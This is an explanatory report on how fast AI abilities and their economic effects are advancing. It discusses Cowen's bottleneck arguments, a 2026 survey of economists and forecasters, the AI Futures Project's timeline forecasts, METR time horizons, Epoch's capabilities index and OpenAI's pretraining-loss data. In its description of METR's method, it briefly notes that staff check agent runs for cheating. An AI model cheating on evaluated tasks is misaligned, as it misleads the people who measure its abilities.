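Cowen's case begins with what economists call cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper, and a growing share of spending goes to the industries that have not improved. Government, education, health care and other sectors that depend on public money already make up much of the American economy, and Cowen expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly. As AI makes other industries more productive, these sectors would account for a larger share of the economy.

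Cowen then applies the O-ring model to teams of people and AI. In basketball, opponents can keep shooting over the worst defender, however good the other four are. He argues that people will soon be the worst performers in mixed teams, so much of a smarter model's extra ability will go to waste. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests that extra intelligence raises output only modestly. The O-ring argument is strong where a person has to understand and approve each step, but much weaker where AI does the entire job, because no human teammate is left to limit its output.

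Cowen's last piece of evidence is that American growth has seldom been far from 2 percent for long, despite depressions, wars and a long series of inventions. He admits that he can't explain this steadiness, but thinks anyone who predicts a very different rate should be able to. The record is evidence against sudden jumps within the industrial era. It is weaker evidence against a change as large as industrialization, because the steady growth began only after industrialization.

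An extra half a percentage point would raise annual growth from 2 to 2.5 percent. The economy would then double in 28 years instead of 35, and after 30 years it would be about 16 percent larger than at 2 percent growth. Cowen says the world would be very different within a few decades, though people who don't follow the news closely might notice little from one year to the next. Measured by output alone, a 16 percent gain would be far from transformative. The gain is close to the one in Jones and Tonetti's slow case, although Cowen used no formal model.

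### Experiments, building sites and permission

AI would affect some kinds of bottlenecks differently from others. Some consist of work that a capable AI could do, while others consist of waiting or getting people to agree.

AI can do much of the work in a physical experiment, but it can't eliminate waits such as the time a crop takes to grow. Simulation helps most where scientists already know the underlying rules well. Narayanan and Kapoor point to knowledge about people and societies, where the rules are less well understood and learning more often requires trials on people. Societies limit such trials because they can cause harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits should stay.

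AI could shorten the development of each drug only modestly and still greatly increase the number of drugs approved each year. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and another eight to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the whole process shrinks from 12 years to 8.4, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. But ten times as many drugs could enter trials each year, and if there were enough patients, doctors and regulators to test them, ten times as many would come out eight years later. The time needed for testing would only delay the increase, whereas a fixed capacity for trials would limit it until that capacity grew. Cowen's example is about limited capacity. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate at which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them becomes the limit.

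AI might also shorten some of the waiting in drug trials by finding better early signs of whether a drug works. Someone would still have to check those signs against what eventually happened to patients, so diseases whose outcomes appear quickly would benefit first.

Construction delays matter most at the beginning, when people have to build the power stations, laboratories and robot factories that a faster economy needs. The American power industry had to invest heavily in large central stations between 1910 and 1920 before factories got cheap electricity. Better planning can't shorten every step. Concrete, for example, normally takes about four weeks to reach its design strength. Such steps set a minimum time for each building, but crews can put up many buildings at once, so construction is more likely to delay the first years of an industrial acceleration than to stop it later.

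Regulation slows AI mainly where errors can hurt people. The FDA supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to remain the norm in such fields, and they expect new kinds of accident to lead to new rules. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading seems to have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading. However, governments can remove legal delays quickly, unlike natural ones such as a growing season.

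Public resistance may outlast all of these obstacles. Cowen mentions workers who simply hate AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists organized opposition among the reasons to expect slow diffusion. Its reasons to expect fast diffusion include the possibility that AI solves the problems of its own deployment. AI could write the training manuals, connect the old databases and prepare the safety case for a regulator, but winning over people who stand to lose their jobs is a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, opponents will have to be compensated, outvoted or bypassed.

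### Ways around the slow parts

New companies could adopt AI even if existing ones are reluctant to. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) responds to an argument from the financial firm Citadel Securities that AI may improve itself but businesses will not adopt it at the same accelerating pace. The post counters with the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms displace old ones. A company that starts with AI has no old workflow to redesign, much as a factory built in the 1920s had no steam engine to scrap.

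This reply is convincing for software, design, marketing and other fields that anyone can enter. It is less convincing for hospitals, schools, courts and public agencies, where customers can't easily leave and newcomers need licenses or public funding. New firms also lack the unwritten knowledge of established ones, although they can hire people who have it. New firms would therefore displace old ones fastest outside the sectors that worry Cowen, and those sectors would make up a growing share of what remains.

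Competition could also discourage delay, since a company or country that waits may lose to one that doesn't. Self-driving cars in the United States are a partial counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor describe Waymo as the most cautious of four leading developers and also the most successful. Cruise moved faster, lost its license after safety failures and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators could revoke licenses, so companies that rushed risked losing theirs.

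Rivalry can speed up adoption without adding much to growth. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer and better filings, neither can stop without putting itself at a disadvantage, but the court still decides only one case. Narayanan and Kapoor see this pattern in legal services and parts of science.

No regulator can stop rival states from using AI by revoking a license, and the pressure to adopt early is probably strongest in war. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. Their case for gradual change is therefore mainly about civilian life, and armed forces could adopt AI much sooner than hospitals or schools do.

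## What do forecasters expect, and how well have they judged the pace so far?

Forecasters who have put numbers on these arguments disagree widely. Economists in a large survey expect even very capable AI to add only about one percentage point to yearly economic growth. A small group that models AI research expects machines to take over that research in 2027. Nobody can score the long-range forecasts yet, but some shorter-range ones can now be checked.

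### The 2026 economic survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

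Respondents gave a probability to each of three descriptions of what AI would be able to do in 2030. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people. Respondents were free to assume that regulation or habit would delay its use.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | does almost all jobs that take five days | surpasses all freelance engineers |
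| Research | reviews literature like a capable PhD student | runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | shortens years of research to months or days |
| Robots | unload dishwashers in some homes | do the dishes as fast as people | can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters' | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| The public's | 41% | 41% | 18% |

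Respondents then forecast the American economy, first based on their overall view of the future and then assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. The table shows the median answers for the overall view and the rapid scenario. Labor-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62 percent.

| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–29 | If rapid | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | If rapid | Participation, 2050 | If rapid |
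|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists expect labor force participation to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progress is slow, mainly because the population is aging. In the rapid scenario, they expect it to fall to 55 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

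The economists' forecasts imply that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than under their overall forecast. That is a large gain, but the country has seen such growth before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, notes that 1992–2001 was the last ten-year period in which growth exceeded 3.5 percent. The economists also expect total-factor productivity to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, which is below the 3 to 5 percent that Brynjolfsson and colleagues' definition of transformative AI requires. Even if machines surpass people at most mental and physical work by 2030, then, the median economist does not expect a transformation by that definition 15 to 20 years later.

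The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s is 1 to 7 percent a year. Among all respondents, the one-fifth who forecast the highest growth for 2030 mostly expected scientific breakthroughs from AI to outweigh every obstacle. Some doubted that American output would still be a meaningful statistic.

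Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the pool of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't show whether economists willing to spend eight hours on the survey think differently about AI from those who declined. The survey also displayed past growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those figures.

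### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people's forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly because they expect different progress in AI itself. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in the economists' forecasts. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, then imagined picking a scenario at random, picking an economist, and drawing an outcome from that economist's distribution. The variance of the result has four parts. For growth up to 2030 they are:

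| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, at least about their respondents.

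The 0.3 percent is small partly because these economists think growth depends little on which scenario occurs. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7 and 20 percent. They expect that scenario to add about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 7 to 20 percent changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.1 points. They differ far more on growth *within* the rapid scenario, where the middle half of forecasts range from 2.9 to 4.5 percent. For someone who thought the rapid scenario would bring growth of 30 percent a year, the same change in probability would add more than three points. The finding therefore holds for people who expect moderate effects, but Cunningham could still be right about the gap between them and people who expect explosive growth.

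The scenarios are also broad. Two economists may both assume "rapid" progress while one pictures AI that barely meets the description and the other pictures AI far beyond it. The calculation then counts some of their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

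### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. They wrote it one period at a time, each following from the last, and drew on trends, war games and comments from experts. When they published it in April 2025, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI. Their medians were somewhat later, because there were many more ways for AGI to come late than early.

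The group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, now updates its forecasts every few months with a mathematical model of AI research. It defines its milestones by what a leading AI company would choose:

- An *automated coder* exists when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when the company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
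- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | automated coder in 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) or the early 2030s (Eli Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

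The February figures come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), and the April figures from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Since August, the group has forecast what is technically feasible if nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause ordered by a government or a company would not prove its forecasts wrong.

In the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) rely most on uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what programmers get done. In their simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May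 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to late 2027.

The group also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue and from time horizons, a measure whose extrapolation is contested. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the uncertain inputs to all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased.

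Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the increase. The forecasters calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

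They then used the same model but kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, three months away. The date was later when they also required the histories to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

A model that gives a probability below 4 percent to an event that happens three months later probably has a flaw. Lifland and colleagues looked for one and reached no firm conclusion, so the filtered dates may have the same flaw. The new forecasts also depend heavily on a rough estimate for one company, Anthropic. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were 1.3 times, the August model would have been much less wrong.

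In February, Kokotajlo's median for takeoff, the time from full coding automation to superintelligence, was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. The August model gives very short takeoffs a lower probability, because improved algorithms now have an effect only once a company has trained a new system with them. Both forecasters still expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland's main reason is that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

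### How much a date depends on the question

*AI 2027* notes that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. But small differences in what people mean by AGI can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of this 69-year gap to the time needed to deploy the machines, but they report that rewording the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

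The median dates for both questions were earlier than in a survey one year before, by 13 years for AI outperforming people at every task and by 48 years for full automation. Forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier. This shared shift toward earlier dates is better evidence than any single date, although the forecasters follow the same news and read one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions.

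The AI Futures Project avoids some of this vagueness by defining its milestones in terms of what a company would choose. An automated coder, for example, has arrived when a company would rather give up its programmers than its AI. But no company will face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess when the milestone had been reached.

### The odds of a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) asked about abruptness more directly, by defining an acceleration and asking how likely it was. In this pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2029, some two-year period would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

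The study measured progress by *effective compute*, which counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much power to reach a given performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Since no single test suits both weak and strong models, a hypothetical panel of experts would judge, based on economic value, which models performed equally well.

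The AI experts' median probability of such an acceleration was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When both groups assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. Assuming success at day-long research tasks changed neither group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected that success by 2027.

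The groups remained far apart on what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration of AI, but the gap did not close. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would massively change energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects because of physical barriers and human intervention.

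With 18 participants, replacing one or two people could have changed the medians noticeably. On several questions, the answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also says that its experts do not represent the field. The numbers are best read as a record of how two kinds of forecaster reason.

### Scoring forecasts of pace

A forecast can get the dates wrong and still be roughly right about what happens, so Lifland and Kokotajlo score each numerical prediction in *AI 2027* by how fast the real quantity moved compared with the scenario. A score of 0.5 means it moved half as fast. In February 2026, they put the overall score for the 2025 predictions at about 0.65. In the scenario, takeoff starts about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 0.65 of that pace, it would run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

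| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall score depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 0.58 to 0.66 by averaging over categories of prediction, but 0.75 or 0.84 by averaging over individual predictions. The time-horizon prediction scored 1.04 against a typical run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 against the curve they had published, which contained an error. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers when the scenario began, so part of the shortfall in that uplift comes from a starting estimate that was too high.

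Forecasters have an interest in how their own forecasts score, so outside checks are useful. One such check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found in September 2025 that reality was about a month behind the scenario after six months, a score of roughly 0.8. It also noted that these early predictions were the easiest to check. As more data came in during 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its own estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9.

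If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, by November AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, although most other measures had been behind it in August. An abrupt takeoff depends more on this contribution than on anything else the group tracks, but the contribution is also one of the hardest things to observe from outside.

Other forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. Respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of the year, but it was 81 percent. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. A test becomes a poor measure of pace when scores approach the maximum. For example, going from 72 to 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified means eliminating almost half of the remaining failures, some of which may be due to faulty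 test questions.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared many forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted six months ahead typically took 6 to 18 months. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which some readers had dismissed as hype, were also too slow.

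A forecaster could greatly underestimate AI's progress on one kind of programming and overestimate it on another in the same year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's standard tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon is only a third to half as long as on METR's.

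This record is a reason to give less weight to superforecasters' low probabilities of fast AI progress, because their skill at geopolitical questions did not carry over well to AI. It is little evidence about the accuracy of their economic growth forecasts, because the predictions that can be checked so far mostly concern benchmarks, products and company revenue over a year or two. Rapid gains in all of these are compatible with ordinary economic growth.

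### From similar abilities to different growth

In the 2026 survey, economists gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and AI experts gave 62 percent. But assuming rapid progress, the AI experts expect economic growth of 5.3 percent a year in the late 2040s, while the economists expect 3.5 percent. METR's pilot study also found agreement on AI's abilities and disagreement on the consequences.

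In their written answers, the economists mostly attributed their modest forecasts to slow and uneven adoption. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, political conflict and an aging population. A few pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. These are the bottleneck arguments for expecting change to take decades. Someone who accepts them can greatly raise their estimate of AI's abilities without changing their growth forecast much. In line with this, a separate panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

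The two sides may also imagine different futures after 2030. The rapid scenario describes AI's abilities in 2030 but not what happens next. A respondent who imagines AI staying near that level will forecast much less growth by 2050 than one who expects it to improve itself into superintelligence.

The economists and the AI Futures Project differ widely even on what AI will be able to do. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance by 2030, whereas the project's forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. The rapid scenario also requires capable robots, and the economists answered at least eight months earlier, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap.

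Respondents forecast growth separately for each scenario, so their economic reasoning can be scored even if they misjudged AI progress. If AI matches the rapid scenario in 2030, their forecasts for that scenario can be compared with actual growth. Growth near 3 percent would support the economists' view that bottlenecks limit growth, but only for the years to 2030, and a surge could still follow.

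## How fast are AI abilities improving?

On the two best-known measures, time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI progress became roughly twice as fast around 2024. A newer measure, based on how well OpenAI's models predict text, has improved much faster since early 2026. But time horizons and the index rely mostly on tasks a computer can score, and AI does considerably worse on the work people actually give it.

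### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an online page that the group keeps up to date, describes how to compute a time horizon:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where there are no reliable times, METR uses expert estimates.
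2. An AI agent with access to software tools attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 percent.

The curve has the form

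chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which (*t*/*h*)ᵏ equals 1/4, and it can be far shorter than *h*. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives figures of 14 hours at 50 percent and 1 hour at 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That makes *k* about 0.53, which is a very flat curve. Doubling a task's length from 14 to 28 hours lowers the chance of success only from 50 to 41 percent.

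A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average across tasks, and individual tasks can differ widely from it. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

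The values below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except for two. The value for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the value for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took it from the news site The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
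|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, but the doubling time was about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three for those from 2025 alone. By November 2026, according to Faisal, the doubling time was 3.6 months. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every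 3.6 months.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By November, AI had reached a horizon of one working week, which matches the higher figure if a working week is 40 hours.

### When the tasks run out

To find where a curve crosses 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Its hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. Cotra notes that METR also had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and had more often guessed how long they would take people instead of measuring it. As a result, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR originally estimated 14.5 hours, then lowered that to about 12 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single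 task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

Much of this sensitivity comes from the flatness of the curve. If Opus 4.6 succeeded on 55 percent of 14-hour tasks instead of 50 percent, its horizon would be about 20 hours; at 45 percent, it would be less than 10. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee expects that many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt such a task. METR nevertheless added much longer tasks, as well as tasks that require judgment, in its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue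 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons changed much more; counting people's failed attempts, for instance, raised them by 28 to 47 percent. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

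A doubling of AI's time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models moved through most of this easier range between GPT-4 and o1, when horizons doubled about every six months. Horizons have since grown faster even though the added tasks are harder, so Fithian's correction makes the recent acceleration look larger.

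Many people expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. They argue that an AI that can plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months. A commenter on Todd's post objects that this isn't true of people, since a junior programmer who can build a large feature alone may still be unable to lead a project of a million lines. METR has so far found little support for a shrinking doubling time. For models released up to March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a hyperbola.

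### Many benchmarks, one score

Most other tests of AI become uninformative within a few years. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, appeared in 2020, when the best model scored 44 percent. GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, and later models have stayed between 88 and 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. Researchers have to connect old tests to new ones to track progress over longer periods.

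The research group Epoch AI does this with the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines 37 benchmarks by Todd's count. It gives each model an ability *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that were never scored on the same test can still be compared if other models were scored on both tests.

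The benchmark results don't determine this index's zero point or the size of a point. Adding 100 to every *C* and *D* leaves every expected score unchanged, and so does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every *a*. Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A score of 160 isn't "twice" 80 in any useful sense, and gaining five points near the top may take more or less work than gaining five points lower down.

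Rates of change on the index are easier to interpret. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162, with a 90 percent interval of 159 to 166. That interval covers almost half a year of progress at the current pace, so one new model's score isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up.

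Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a similar rise in the index. At the older rates of 6 index points and 1.7 doublings a year, that rise is about 3.5 points. At the newer rates of 14 points and 3.3 doublings a year, it is about 4. Analysts use this kind of relationship to estimate horizons for models that METR hasn't measured.

A record of the best score in the industry can also hide differences between companies. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argued that the faster trend of 2024 was OpenAI's, and that progress in Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. If so, each company sped up once, at different times, and the industry's pace did not double twice. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, fits this reading. Todd reports that Mythos represented about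 six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the index. But converted to Epoch's scale, it was roughly on the industry's existing trend.

### Epoch's test for acceleration

An upward bend in a chart may be noise, and a flexible curve can fit noise very well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) therefore compared curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. It used four metrics: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test with unusually tight limits.

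For each metric, Epoch tried eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to early data, such as index scores up to June 2024, and measured how far off the curve's predictions were over the next six months. Then it added one more data point and repeated the test. Epoch also dropped observations and compared the curves again, to check that the choice of the curve that predicted best did not depend on a single AI model.

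On three of the four metrics, a single straight line from 2023 onward was a clearly worse predictor than curves that allowed for acceleration. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies have not trained their models for such conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the rate of improvement.

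The cause of the acceleration is less clear than its date. In the same few months, companies began to use more computing power to run each model and to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and the three metrics that accelerated cover those subjects. Epoch cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

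The choice of curve matters for forecasting takeoff because two straight lines describe a single speedup followed by steady progress, while a hyperbola implies that progress will keep accelerating. On any single metric, several of the accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely. The size and date of the speedup are also uncertain. Epoch AI earlier estimated that progress on the index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, but that progress on METR's time horizons sped up by only 40 percent, in October of that year.

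### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The newest evidence comes from pretraining, when a developer trains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. This happens before the model learns to answer questions or solve problems. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

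In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. OpenAI had tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The table shows OpenAI's figures as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text, assuming natural logarithms.

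| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two connected straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

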